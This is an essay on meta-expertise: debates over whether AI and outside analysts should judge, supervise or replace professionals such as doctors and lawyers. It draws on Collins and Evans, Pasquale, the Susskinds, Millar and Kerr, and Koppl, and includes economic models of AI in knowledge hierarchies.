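# Meta-expertise: AI placed above or instead of human professionals

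## What meta-expertise means and how AI became part of it

Meta-expertise is a claimed ability to judge, direct or replace the experts in a field from outside that field. A hospital manager who has never performed surgery claims it by scoring the hospital's surgeons with a formula. The formula might count deaths and readmissions within thirty days of an operation and adjust for the patients' age and illnesses. The manager then gives the best-ranked surgeons more operating time and sends the worst-ranked a warning. A surgeon near the bottom may object that she takes the patients her colleagues turn away, or that thirty days is too short to tell whether a new hip works. The manager may answer that without a count, patients have only the surgeons' word for how good the surgeons are. Such disputes are much older than AI, but software can now check a decision while the professional is still making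 it, and in some fields it can make the decision itself. The people who write the formulas can therefore claim much more meta-expertise than they used to.

### Two uses of the word

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use "meta-expertise" for the ways in which people judge expertise that they may not share. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale uses it for the claim of economists and computer scientists to say what other experts' work is worth. Collins and Evans are describing something everybody does, sometimes well. Pasquale is naming a bid for authority, and he distrusts it. (Business writers have a third, looser use: MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East calls meta-expertise the human worker's new advantage in an economy full of AI. That has little to do with either.)

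The sociologists' sense is close to an older one in philosophy. The survey article *Experts* notes that Alvin Goldman was using the word in 2001 for expertise on who is an expert in some field. Collins and Evans (2007) then included it in what they called a periodic table of expertises, in *Rethinking Expertise*. The table is based on tacit knowledge, which practitioners cannot fully put into words and newcomers pick up only by spending time among them. Its highest specialist grade is contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. The next grade down is interactional expertise, fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. *Expertise and public policy* (Thomas and Buckmaster, 2013), a guide for Australian parliamentarians, gives the example of a music teacher who can teach an instrument without being able to play it.

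The meta-expertises form a separate part of the table and differ in how much the judge has to know about the field. Two of them require no knowledge of it. Ubiquitous discrimination is the ordinary social sense people use to size up a salesman or a politician, applied to experts. People consider whether an expert behaves like a scientist, whether other scientists take her seriously, and who pays her. Local discrimination is the same sense sharpened by experience of particular people or places. For example, people living near the Sellafield nuclear plant in north-west England doubted official reassurances about radiation because they remembered being misled by earlier ones. Both kinds help a person decide whom to believe, but they don't show what is true about the technical question. Collins and Evans call them "transmuted" expertises because they turn a social judgment into a technical one.

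The remaining three draw on some acquaintance with the work. A technical connoisseur can tell good tiling from bad without being able to lay a tile. Downward discrimination is the ability to use a little knowledge to spot somebody who knows less. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) mentions a protester who thought genetically modified crops would be radioactive because their developers had used radioactive markers, a mistake that somebody with a very slight knowledge of science can spot. Referred expertise is skill carried over from another field, and the 2016 paper splits it in two. A physicist who brings technical knowledge into a new specialty has to learn that specialty's language first. A manager who has spent years among scientists can be useful without learning as much, because she knows when to discount a researcher's loud insistence that a rival's idea will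 never work. The hospital manager might have plenty of that second skill.

Collins and Evans say that outsiders to a field can judge its experts by credentials, track record and experience, and they trust experience most. The manager's formula turns a track record into a number, which is where the two uses of "meta-expertise" overlap. Their scheme gives the manager good reason to look at the record, but no reason to rank the formula above the judgment of people who know surgery, which is the step that concerns Pasquale. A reviewer of their book in American Scientist objected that its typology suits problems that plainly belong to one specialty, and works less well when "many specialties, specialists and mediators are in contention". A dispute over a ranking among surgeons, health economists and software engineers is a problem of this second kind.

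### From economics to AI

Pasquale described meta-expertise before he used the term. In *Relocating the Knowledge Problem* (2017), he argued that business leaders who expected software to replace doctors, teachers and lawyers were naive about the quality of their data and about how those fields make progress. In *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, he wrote that people who want to replace professionals break a profession into jobs, the jobs into tasks, and each task into observing something, processing the information and acting on the result. When a doctor's work is described this way, a specialist in information processing can seem better placed than a doctor to improve it.

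Frank Pasquale's book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) argued that AI should complement professionals, not replace them, but it does not use the term "meta-expertise". He said so in December 2020 in a Money on the Left podcast interview, *New Laws of Robotics with Frank Pasquale*, and said he was developing the idea for an Oxford handbook. He told the hosts that the meta-experts were especially economists and engineers "who think they're experts about how other experts should run their lives". In FUTURES Podcast's *New Laws of Robotics w/ Frank Pasquale*, he defined them as people known for their skill in code, quantitative analysis and algorithms who claim to judge the value of what other experts do.

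Pasquale's chapter appeared in 2023 as "Battle of the Experts: The Strange Career of Meta-Expertise", in *The Oxford Handbook of Expertise and Democratic Politics*. According to a review of the handbook, *What expertise, for what, and whose democratic politics?*, the chapter describes economists and computer scientists as the people who typically claim the job of evaluating experts, and disputes their claim to do it neutrally. Some people whose politics differ from Pasquale's are also suspicious of the role. The free-market blog Cafe Hayek (2020) reprinted a remark by the economist Roger Koppl that nobody can be a "grand meta-expert", because such a person would have to know everything.

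In the 2020 interview, Pasquale also gave his account of the path from economics to AI. In the later twentieth century, scholars of law and economics at the University of Chicago proposed that courts decide tort cases (claims for harm, such as negligence) by asking which rule gave people the best incentives to avoid preventable harm, rather than whether the defendant had acted wrongly. With enough data, an equation could supply the answer. Richard Posner, the movement's leading figure, fitted the model to past cases and, in Pasquale's telling, dismissed whatever did not fit as bad law. The financial crisis of 2008 then damaged the economists' standing, and AI took over their role.

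Pasquale's example of the newer programme is a paper on "micro-directives". Lawyers usually have to choose between a rule, which is clear but crude, and a standard, which is flexible but vague. An AI with enough data about each driver could avoid that choice by setting personal speed limits, such as forty miles an hour for a nervous beginner and seventy-five for an expert.

This is a hostile history, and Posner doesn't fit it neatly. He trained as a lawyer and sat for decades as a federal appeals judge, so the method came into law partly through one of law's own experts. The line between insiders and outsiders is often blurred in this way.

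The people Pasquale criticises seldom call themselves meta-experts, and they describe their aims differently. Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT write, in a passage Pasquale quotes to dispute it, that "relying on data and algorithms alone usually leads to better decisions and forecasts" than trusting even experienced people. The labour economist David Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, hopes instead for a chance "to extend expertise to a larger set of workers", so that people without a doctor's or lawyer's full training could do some of the work that doctors and lawyers now do. Neither proposal sets out to belittle experts, but both are, in Pasquale's sense, claims by people outside medicine and law about how those fields should divide their work.

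### What makes an occupation a profession

Such claims meet more resistance in medicine than in, say, warehousing, because medicine is a profession. The Australian Council of Professions' *What is a Profession?* defines a profession mainly by special knowledge gained through high-level training, adherence to ethical standards, and readiness to use that knowledge in the interest of others. A textbook chapter, *Teachers and the Teaching Profession*, adds self-government, which means that professional bodies decide who may enter and whom to expel, and members look to their peers more than to their superiors for direction. The chapter also warns that no occupation matches the whole list. The ethical part seems to be the hardest to leave out, since *Revisiting the concept of a profession* found some ethical element in every definition it examined except those in dictionaries.

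These features rest on a bargain in which the law keeps unqualified people out and the qualified promise in exchange to uphold standards. ARBV, which regulates architects in the Australian state of Victoria, states this openly in *Architects' status as professionals*. Critics think the bargain serves the public poorly. An interviewer for the LPE Project told Pasquale that both centrists and libertarians condemn professions as "anticompetitive guilds". If that criticism is right, having an outsider judge professionals by a formula is a remedy. Pasquale defends professions because they give power over the work to the people closest to those it serves, so that teachers, for example, can refuse exam software that films their students.

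Most people who write the formulas work under no such bargain. Unlike the surgeons their formulas rank, they usually have no licence that they could lose for seriously poor work. Paul Starr's chapter in the Oxford handbook is about why computing and similar occupations have professionalised only to a limited degree.

### Assisting, supervising and replacing

AI can stand in three different relations to a professional, which a routine prescription renewal can illustrate. A 58-year-old woman has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for three years and is about to run out. Before her prescription is renewed, a person or an AI system has to check her recent blood-pressure readings, her last blood test for kidney function and potassium, any side effects such as a dry cough, and any new medicine, such as daily ibuprofen, that could harm her kidneys in combination with lisinopril.

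In an assisting role, the AI informs a professional, who makes the decision. For example, the software collects a patient's readings, flags that her last potassium test was fourteen months ago, and suggests renewing her prescription and ordering a new test. Her doctor then decides what to do, and can override the suggestion without anyone's permission.

When an AI supervises a doctor, the doctor acts first and the AI checks, scores, limits or overrules him. If he renews the drug for a year, the software might detect the old test and cut the renewal to thirty days, refuse to send it to the pharmacy until he types in a reason, or let it through and lower his monthly safety score. The arrangement can also change how patients see the doctor and the AI. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) describes earlier findings on human advisers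 whose work an AI checked. People trusted an adviser less after a mistake even when the AI had corrected it, while their trust in the AI depended comparatively little on how the adviser performed.

In a replacing role, no professional decides the case. The woman answers questions on her phone, and the software compares her answers with her records and sends the renewal to the pharmacy. The US state of Utah has allowed this in a pilot. Doctors may have helped write the rules and may later audit a sample of renewals, but no doctor reviews her renewal before the software issues it.

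These roles are not always distinct in practice. A doctor who approves two hundred suggested renewals in an hour is formally responsible for the decisions, but the software in effect makes nearly all of them. A product's role can also change. Pasquale recalls that the first sellers of robot anaesthetists promised to replace human anaesthetists, then had great difficulty getting regulators to approve the machines as safe and effective. He describes alternatives in which one anaesthetist watches over several machines, or the machine's routines run as an extra safeguard during an ordinary procedure.

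### Who chose the goal, the data and the test

For each of the three roles, whether outsiders are in charge also depends on who picked the AI's goal, data and test. Doctors can set these terms even when an AI replaces one of them, and an AI that only assists a doctor can work on terms that no doctor would have chosen.

For the woman on lisinopril, the goal might be a blood pressure reading below 140/90, fewer strokes, fewer falls among patients whom the drug makes dizzy, or fewer paid consultations. Software built for one of these goals will renew slightly different prescriptions from software built for another. The reading is only a proxy, an easily measured substitute for the strokes and heart attacks that matter. The data could come from the clinic, where nerves raise some patients' blood pressure, or from a cuff at home. The developers could test the software by how often it agrees with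 doctors' past decisions, or by an outcome such as patients' health a year later. Software that copied doctors perfectly, including their bad habits, would score perfectly on agreement but might leave patients no healthier.

Some treatment goals are harder to define than a target blood pressure. Pasquale asks whether therapists agree on what counts as a "cure" in psychotherapy, and whether a patient with a slight joint ache should live with it, take a drug or have physical therapy. Someone has to answer such questions before an algorithm can optimise treatment.

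Letting domain experts, the people trained and practised in the field, make the choice does not make it neutral. The same essay describes how American physicians' groups began writing guidelines for common conditions in the 1960s and ended up with at least five for congestive heart failure alone. When litigants started using guidelines as evidence in malpractice suits, doctors who usually worked for the defence wrote loose ones that accepted a wide range of treatment, and doctors who usually worked for plaintiffs wrote strict ones.

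Automated judging can be built around domain experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that regulators can order evaluations of AI but rarely know a field well enough to design the criteria. Its method turns experts' reasoning into written standards, which AI judges then apply. In a first trial, on how AI systems report the news, the judges matched the experts' consensus on the quality of cited sources and the neutrality of answers. The trial evaluated AI systems, not journalists, but someone could use the same method to evaluate human professionals.

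Even who counts as a domain expert can be disputed. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, British government scientists treated radioactive contamination on the Cumbrian fells as a matter of isotopes, soil and vegetation, and left out the sheep farmers, who knew how the animals lived on that land. Collins and colleagues see this as a failure of what they call technical formulation, which means deciding which kinds of expertise a problem needs. They would leave that decision to people who know the field, helped by social scientists who study how experts work. They would leave political framing, which means choosing what the problem is and which priorities come first, to citizens. Most medical goals involve both kinds of decision. Doctors should decide which blood test is needed before a prescription is renewed. But the woman taking the drug should have a say in how much dizziness is worth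 putting up with for a lower risk of stroke, and neither her doctor nor the software's designers can work that out without asking her.

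## The arguments for and against letting outsiders judge experts

The first argument for letting outsiders into a profession is that most people cannot afford a first-rate lawyer or doctor, and many never see any lawyer or doctor. Richard Susskind, who worked on legal AI in the 1980s, and his son Daniel, an economist, base a general argument about professional work on this complaint. *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018) describes two futures. In one, doctors and lawyers use technology to do their usual work more efficiently. In the other, machines gradually take over the work, either alone or operated by people very unlike traditional professionals. The Susskinds expect both to happen side by side for some time, and the second to prevail in the long run.

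### The Susskinds on what clients want

Their argument for welcoming replacement runs roughly like this:

1. People go to professionals because nobody can know everything. What they want is the practical expertise that solves their problem.
2. The professions control access to that expertise under a bargain with the state, and they now do the job badly. They cost too much, they rely on old methods, laypeople cannot follow what they do, and the best of them serve a lucky few.
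3. Technology can increasingly produce and spread the same expertise without them.
4. So society should ask how best to produce and distribute expertise, and let go of the assumption that professionals must be the ones to do it.

Professionals usually attack the third step. They say that their work depends on judgment, which they cannot put into rules, so no machine can have it. The Susskinds call this the "AI Fallacy" and admit that they once believed it themselves. In 1988 Richard Susskind helped build a commercial program that told users when it was too late to sue under a British statute. He did it by getting the leading expert on the statute to explain his reasoning. Chess champions could not explain their play that way, so programmers then assumed that no machine would beat one. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by examining up to 330 million moves a second, without copying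 how he thought. The Susskinds conclude that, since clients ask for judgment because they are uncertain, the right question is whether a machine can handle uncertainty better than a person, not whether it can exercise judgment. Their example is a Stanford system that compared photographs of skin lesions with 129,450 past cases and matched leading dermatologists.

This argument works against the view that a machine must reason like a doctor to be as good as one, and it has become more persuasive as AI has progressed since 2018. But "uncertainty" can mean not knowing a fact or not knowing what you want. A patient with a dark mole is uncertain about a fact, which a biopsy can settle. A tenant whose landlord offers her £4,000 to drop a claim may know her exact chances in court and still be unsure whether she would rather have the money now or an admission that he was wrong. Data from more past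 cases can improve an estimate of her chances, but only she can decide how much the admission matters to her.

Pasquale made a version of this point in *Automating the Professions*, his review of the Susskinds' book in the Los Angeles Review of Books. He accused them of confusing the professional's role with the delivery of expertise. A lawyer owes loyalty to her client and honesty to the court, and has to decide what to do when the two conflict. A teacher has to choose between helping a disruptive pupil and sending him out so that the others can learn. Pasquale also doubted that the software was good enough, and pointed to American regulators' action against phone apps that claimed to detect skin cancer. Those doubts have aged badly, but he also worried about who benefits, and that concern has held up better. Someone who uses an app to sue a large company may face human lawyers with better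 software, and be no closer to justice.

For people who have no lawyer at all, the fair comparison is between AI and nothing. Pasquale would rather tax the wealthy to pay for poor people's access to human experts. That might well be better, but until a government does it, his objection gives people without a lawyer little reason to refuse the app. The Susskinds concede that technology companies could become the new gatekeepers, and call this "a significant threat". They also describe six ways of spreading expertise, only one of which works without people. In another, a nurse with a diagnostic system does work that used to need a doctor.

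### Millar and Kerr on the robot with the better record

The Susskinds' case would lose much of its force if everybody had a good family doctor, but an argument from track records would not. In *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, Millar and Kerr call a robot an expert when strong evidence shows that it consistently performs a well-defined set of tasks better, on average, than the average human expert. Their model was Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson's programmers could read its code but could not predict its answers from it. Millar and Kerr consider this a weak form of the tacit knowledge that Collins and Evans put at the centre of human expertise. They admit that a robot may be unable to explain itself, but argue that a doctor's explanations illustrate her expertise and are not the test of it.

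Millar and Kerr's argument relies on a principle doctors already accept, which is to choose the treatment with the best evidence behind it. If a robot's decisions turn out better than a human expert's, the evidence favors following the robot. So when the two disagree and there is no time to examine their reasons, the robot should decide. Sometimes a doctor will overrule the robot and save the patient. Millar and Kerr call that moral luck, because nothing showed beforehand that her decision was the better one.

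They imagine a robot that is right in nine cases out of ten and a human who is right in seven. If the cases are yes-or-no diagnoses and the robot and the doctor make their mistakes independently, they will disagree in about 34 cases out of 100. The robot will be right in 27 of those and the doctor in 7. A doctor who overruled the robot only in those 7 cases would raise the number of correct diagnoses from 90 to 97. She would still improve on the robot as long as she was right in more than half of the cases where she overruled it.

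Millar and Kerr doubt that doctors can do that, because every expert in a disagreement thinks the evidence is clearly on her side. They make an exception for blatant errors, such as when Watson placed Toronto in the United States. But the doctor may also have information that the robot lacks, perhaps from talking to the patient. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a summary of a statistical test for this. For example, if a doctor expects only one of two patients with identical records to relapse, and guesses of this kind are right more often than chance, she is using information that the software lacks. This can be true even if the software is more accurate overall.

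The argument has two other limits. A robot that beats the average cardiologist may still do worse than the best one, who by the same reasoning should overrule it. And the definition of evidence-based medicine that Millar and Kerr quote combines outside evidence with the clinician's expertise, so a doctor could accept it without agreeing that the record alone should decide. Still, I see no good general answer to the argument within its limits. Humans should stop overriding the robot where the task is well defined, everybody agrees what a good result is, and the overrides do more harm than good.

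### Pasquale on tasks, persons and goals

Pasquale thinks that professional work is seldom well defined, and that people who want to automate it make two mistakes, which he calls reductionism and functionalism.

Reductionism is the belief that a job is the sum of its tasks. Pasquale objects that deciding what the task is is itself part of the job. For example, a patient may wonder whether to take a low-dose aspirin every day, which may prevent a heart attack but may cause stomach bleeding. A reductionist would calculate her cardiac risk score and recommend aspirin above some threshold. But the doctor also has to decide whether to count the strokes that aspirin might prevent, and which of several risk scores to trust. Pasquale adds that nobody can tell beforehand which visits will depend on the patient's values. A woman who came for a routine renewal may mention as she leaves that she has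 stopped taking her tablets because she is afraid of falling, and no doctor will hear this if software handles routine visits.

The aspirin example shows that the choice is hard, but not that a doctor alone makes it well. The point about routine visits is better, and researchers could test it. Doctors could interview a random sample of the patients whom software had classed as routine and count how many needed something else. They should do the same for patients who had just had a hurried appointment, since doctors miss things too. Splitting a job into tasks also doesn't always reduce the expertise it requires. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that automation can raise or lower the expertise needed for the remaining work, depending on which tasks it removes.

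Pasquale uses "functionalism" to mean treating a person as a black box. Lectures and reading go into a student, test answers or a salary come out, and the educator only has to find the input that gives the best output. He objects with the example of a school that locks students in a room with a computer program until they have mastered it. Even if their scores rose, he says, the school should not prefer this to ordinary teaching, because good teachers persuade and encourage, which shows students how to argue and lead. Most people would agree about the locked room, but much of what is wrong with it is that the students are confined. An adult who chooses to learn statistics from a program at home is not wronged in this way, so the example supports limits on how a machine may teach but doesn't show that a human must do the teaching.

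His third objection is that people disagree about the goal within a single case. He describes a patient with advanced heart failure who will probably die within three months. Open-heart surgery offers a 10 percent chance of eleven more months. Assuming failed surgery kills at once, the operation yields 1.1 months on average, so software that maximised expected survival would probably advise against it. A man whose daughter is getting married in six months could reasonably choose it anyway. Pasquale asks whether the answer becomes obvious at a 5 percent chance of nine months, or at a 2 percent chance of five.

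This is a good argument against letting a programmer fix the goal in advance, but a weaker one for leaving the goal to doctors, because the goal is the patient's. Professionals also bring in goals of their own, often where clients can't see them. Fileva warns in *What Do Experts Know?* that what experts present as expert opinion frequently contains values from outside their field. A patient whose surgeon recommends an operation can't easily tell how much of the advice reflects her chances and how much the surgeon's view that doing something is better than waiting. Pasquale himself grants that American doctors routinely perform unnecessary procedures, and that the state has to keep watch over professions that regulate themselves.

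### Who judges the judges?

Pasquale's other main argument is that the need for judges never ends, because if experts need meta-experts to say what their work is worth, the meta-experts need judges too. On the FUTURES Podcast, he asked who these "meta meta experts" would be. In *Expertise and punditry* (2017), the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q, puts a similar question to anyone who wants a well-informed elite to rule: who decides who is well informed, and who chooses the people who decide?

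The regress can arise in hospital rankings. A fair ranking has to adjust for how ill each hospital's patients were. In the south-western United States, Latino patients have tended to live longer than expected from their blood pressure and weight, so a fair ranking might also have to adjust for how many of them each hospital treats. But researchers disagree about why these patients live longer, and the reasons may differ between hospitals. Pasquale asks when the adjusting should stop, and there is no formula for deciding that.

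The regress, in which every judge needs another judge, applies to all audits, including those that professionals carry out on each other. Someone would also have to judge the senior surgeons on a disciplinary board, so if the regress ruled out outside judges, it would rule out inside ones too. In practice people stop the regress by having the parties check one another. In the mid-2000s, insurers in New York and Connecticut rated doctors for "cost-effectiveness", which often meant how profitable the doctors were for the insurer. The doctors sued and won settlements that made the insurers disclose their calculations and let doctors contest their scores. They exposed a bad measure even though nobody in the dispute had final authority over what counted as good medicine.

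An auditor can also find a mistake without being able to do the work. Pasquale cites studies that purported to show that judges sentenced more leniently after lunch than before it, and that judges in one state were harsher on juveniles when their football team had lost. A statistician needs no legal training to see that a football score should not affect a sentence. Pasquale welcomes this sort of analysis and suggests giving judges a snack or a warning, but he rejects having software read the trial record and produce the sentence. He is right to separate the two, since finding a bias doesn't show what the correct sentence was. The auditor may need an insider's help even to find the bias. If a court heard its most serious cases just before lunch, the same pattern would appear whether or not the judges were hungry, and a court clerk would be more likely than a statistician to know about the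 schedule.

How much the public can contribute is in dispute. In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson (2025) argues against three ethicists who hold that someone has expert authority only if the public regards them as an expert. He thinks the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

### Koppl on divided knowledge

Roger Koppl objects to a "grand meta-expert", who would have to know everything. In Econlib's *Which Experts Matter in a Pandemic?*, he argued in March 2020 that the division of labour leaves each person knowing some things and not others. A government deciding on a lockdown hears from epidemiologists about infections, from economists about bankruptcies and from psychologists about isolation. It has no agreed method for weighing one kind of advice against another.

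A reader named Tom DeMeo replied that the head of a car company knows less than one percent of what it takes to build a car, yet the cars get built. That is a fair answer to the claim that nobody can direct experts without sharing their knowledge. But a car company soon finds out whether people will buy its cars, while a government that trades schooling against infections can't tell as clearly whether it chose well. The hospital manager who scores surgeons is somewhere in between. She can count deaths within thirty days without knowing everything about surgery, but once she uses the count to decide who operates, she is also judging how much the things it leaves out matter.

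Koppl (2021), in *Public health and expert failure*, defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion. He says the risk of bad advice depends mainly on whether experts have rivals and whether they decide or only advise, and he proposes competition as the remedy.

| | Experts without rivals | Competing experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts decide for others** | Highest risk, as in central economic planning | Intermediate, as with school vouchers |
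| **Experts only advise** | Intermediate, as with religion in a theocracy | Lowest risk, as with consumer magazines |

A single AI system with the power to overrule doctors in every hospital would belong in the top left-hand box. So would a profession that kept out all rivals and made its clients' decisions for them. Pasquale and Koppl are therefore both suspicious of meta-experts, but they want nearly opposite things. Pasquale would strengthen the professions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Best Books of 2019*, which reviews Koppl's book *Expert Failure* favourably, opposes any "guild-like structure" that limits competition among experts. In Koppl's view, an AI company could be a useful rival to doctors, as long as it had rivals too.

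Koppl acknowledges that competition also has a weakness, since an expert with one paying client has a reason to please that client. He cites a private DNA laboratory that went along with an American prosecutor's wish to withhold evidence favourable to the defence. A company that sells surgeons' scores to hospital managers might likewise report what the managers want to hear. Koppl proposes that the client hire several experts who know that others will check their work, but a manager who likes the current scores may not want to pay for a second set.

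### Should AI only complement professionals?

Pasquale proposes, as the first of his four "new laws of robotics", that AI "should complement professionals, not replace them". He argues that somebody close to the patient or pupil should check whether a product works, steer people away from worthless ones, and put things right when the machine makes a mistake. If software marks a test badly, for example, the pupil can take it to her teacher. He does not defend the rule as a way to protect incomes. He told the LPE Project that a teacher who opposed educational AI only to keep her salary would have no better case than horse-and-buggy drivers had against cars.

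In the same 2020 interview, he said that no AI was anywhere near as competent as the median teacher. A rule based on that gap would weaken as models improved. The need for somebody answerable and within reach is a firmer basis for the rule, because it doesn't depend on the gap. But that need doesn't obviously require a professional in every case. For a routine prescription, a pharmacist, a helpline or an appeals office might be enough, and would cost less.

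The rule may also be hard to keep. *The Paradox of Professional Input* (Ganuthula and Balaraman, 2025) argues that experts who work with AI put their unspoken knowledge into words, and so may speed up the automation of their own jobs. When Pasquale told the makers of a will-writing program that it mishandled a class of assets, they thanked him for helping with the next version. He replies that some legal questions have no clear answer to add to the program, so a person has to guide the client through them. That protects lawyers who deal with such questions, but perhaps not those who mostly draft simple wills.

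### What studies could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts. Studies can show whether people without a lawyer do better with an app than with nothing, whether doctors who overrule software are right more than half the time, and how often a "routine" visit turns out not to be routine. They can also show whether competing advisers make fewer mistakes than a single one. *New laws of robotics*, a review of Pasquale's book of the same name, argues that whether measures of success in education erase what is distinctive about each student is partly an empirical question.

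Other disputes would remain even if every study came out the same way. No trial can show whether three months at home are worth more than a year in hospital, or how much accuracy a society should give up to keep a person accountable for each decision. Researchers can find out what most patients prefer, but patients differ, so a doctor cannot infer from that what her own patient wants.

Some questions look factual only because someone has already made a value judgment. Whether software treats patients "better" than doctors depends on the goal, as it did with the blood-pressure drug. The Susskinds, who are more willing than Pasquale to let machines do professional work, ask whether people would be comfortable with a system that decided when to turn off life support. A study could show that such a system predicted recovery more accurately than any doctor, but the family would still have to decide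 what chance of recovery, and what kind of life afterward, was worth waiting for.

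## Economic models of AI above and below human experts

Economists who model expert work mostly leave out questions like the family's choice about life support. They start with problems that have a right answer and ask who should try each one, who should help, and what everyone will earn. Their models cannot settle what medicine or law is for, but economists can use them to work out precisely whose expertise gains value and whose loses it when AI enters a profession, a question Pasquale and the Susskinds argue about loosely.

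### Garicano's knowledge hierarchy

Much of this work builds on a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000. Suppose a law firm handles contract disputes, and nobody can tell how hard a dispute is until somebody has worked on it. If the firm sent every dispute to its best lawyer, she would spend most of her time on cases that a trainee could have handled. So the juniors try everything first and bring her only the cases they can't resolve. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his own job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Garicano showed that giving seniors only the exceptions is the best arrangement when knowledge is tacit. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) explains in a summary of his model that the number of layers, and the number of juniors one senior can help, depend on the costs of acquiring knowledge and passing questions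 upward.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to the hierarchy. Both are economists at IESE Business School in Barcelona. In their version a firm has at most two layers, and each person has a knowledge level between 0 and 1. Difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so somebody at 0.6 solves 60 percent of problems alone. Trying a problem takes one unit of time. A worker who fails can ask a helper, and each question costs the helper a fraction h of a unit, whether or not she has the answer. A worker at level z asks about a share 1 − z of her problems, so the number of workers one helper can serve is

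n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

Better workers ask for help less often, so each helper can support more of them, and the best helpers end up with the best workers. IESE Business School gives the example of law firms, where better associates tend to work with better partners.

In the model, AI turns computing power into any number of agents, all with the same level of expertise. A brilliant lawyer can work only so many hours, but a firm can run as many copies of an AI as its rented computers can support.

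### A worked example

In this illustrative example, each question takes a quarter of a unit of the helper's time (h = 0.25), and the firm has juniors at 0.6, an expert at 0.9, and an AI at 0.8.

If the AI works above the juniors, ten juniors try ten problems and ask it about four, which fills one AI helper's time. The AI can answer the questions between 0.6 and 0.8 in difficulty, so the group solves eight of the ten problems. If the AI works below the expert, it fails on only a fifth of problems, so she can serve twenty AI workers. They pass her four problems, she solves two, and the group solves 18 out of 20.

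If the AI's level then rises to 0.95, the expert can no longer help it, because every problem it refers to her is harder than 0.95 and she can solve nothing above 0.9. She would still spend a quarter of a unit on each question. The firm does better if she tries the problems first and refers the tenth she cannot solve to the AI, which solves half of those. One AI helper can serve 40 people like her, and together they solve 38 problems out of 40. A person at 0.99 could still help 80 AI workers, so the AI does not rank above everyone.

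Pay changes too. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful enough for some AI agents to work alone, so renting an agent costs what it produces alone. If each agent solves 0.8 problems on average, twenty AI workers cost the equivalent of 16 solved problems and solve 18 with the expert's help. That leaves her 2, compared with the 0.9 she would earn working alone. Ten juniors with an AI helper solve 8 and pay 0.8 for the help, which leaves each of them 0.72. If the expert helped the juniors instead, they would solve 9, but she would have to match their 0.72 each. That would leave her 1.8, so she works with the AI.

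When the AI reaches 0.95, each junior's pay rises to about 0.86 and the expert's falls to about 0.93. The expert can solve the same problems as before, but a firm can now get better answers by renting the AI at the going price.

### AI that does the work and AI that only advises

The AI in this example can do the work itself. Ide and Talamàs call it autonomous and compare it with AI that can only answer questions, either because of technical limits or because the law forbids it to do more. An AI that only advises earns nothing on its own, so its price falls to zero when computing power is plentiful. The table shows pay in solved problems, for a case where there are more juniors than the experts could help.

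| AI's level and role | Junior at 0.6 | Expert at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, autonomous | 0.72 | 2.00 |
| 0.8, advice only | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.95, autonomous | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 0.95, advice only | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With free advice at 0.8, the juniors keep everything they solve. The expert has no AI workers to help, and juniors will not work under her for less than the 0.8 they can earn without her. If ten work under her, she is left with 1.0.

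In the full model, which has people at every level, the least knowledgeable again do best with AI that only advises and the most knowledgeable with autonomous AI. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, because some computers would stand idle if AI only advised. Regulators who limited AI to giving advice would therefore narrow the differences in pay but reduce output. Pasquale wants AI to complement professionals. In this model, a strict rule to that effect would leave the most knowledgeable worse off than autonomous AI would, although his critics suspect such rules of protecting the people at the top.

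The example cannot show who gains compared with having no AI, because that depends on how scarce experts were. Before AI, the expert earned 3.0 if there were too few experts and 0.9 if there were too many. In the full model, an AI at the level of an ordinary worker takes over routine work and pushes the best human workers up into helping. The top experts switch to helping AI, so the remaining juniors get weaker helpers and end up worse off if the AI is weak enough. An AI at the level of a former helper pushes the weakest human helpers down into routine work, and both the least and the most knowledgeable people gain. People at about the AI's level lose in both cases. The very best gain as long as answering questions takes little time and the AI cannot solve everything.

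The same AI can also have opposite effects in two countries. Advising others takes less knowledge where few people have much training, so an AI that only does routine work in a rich country might advise people in a poor one.

"Above" means something milder here than it does to Pasquale. The AI at the top of this hierarchy has an assisting role. It handles only the cases workers send it and overrules no one, unlike software that cuts a doctor's renewal from a year to thirty days. The AI at the bottom has a replacing role in every case it does not pass upward.

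Ide and Talamàs cite Berger and colleagues' study of job advertisements as evidence. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employers advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones, as the model predicts for a basic autonomous AI. Trials of AI advisers, by contrast, often found the largest gains among the least skilled, which fits AI that only advises. The model can accommodate both findings, but other explanations are possible, since much else changed in the job market after 2022. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) reviewed a wider set of studies and found that experiments favour moving people from doing the work to specifying and checking it, but that this shift barely shows in labour-market data.

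### Which part of the job the machine takes

Autor and Thompson model jobs instead of firms. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks and assume that a worker must be able to do every task that a machine does not. Workers therefore qualify only if they can do the hardest remaining task. If automation removes the simple tasks, the job requires more expertise, fewer people qualify, and pay rises. If it removes the hard tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

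Their main example is two kinds of American clerk whose routine work went to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost pricing and record-keeping, the skilled part of their work, and kept counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

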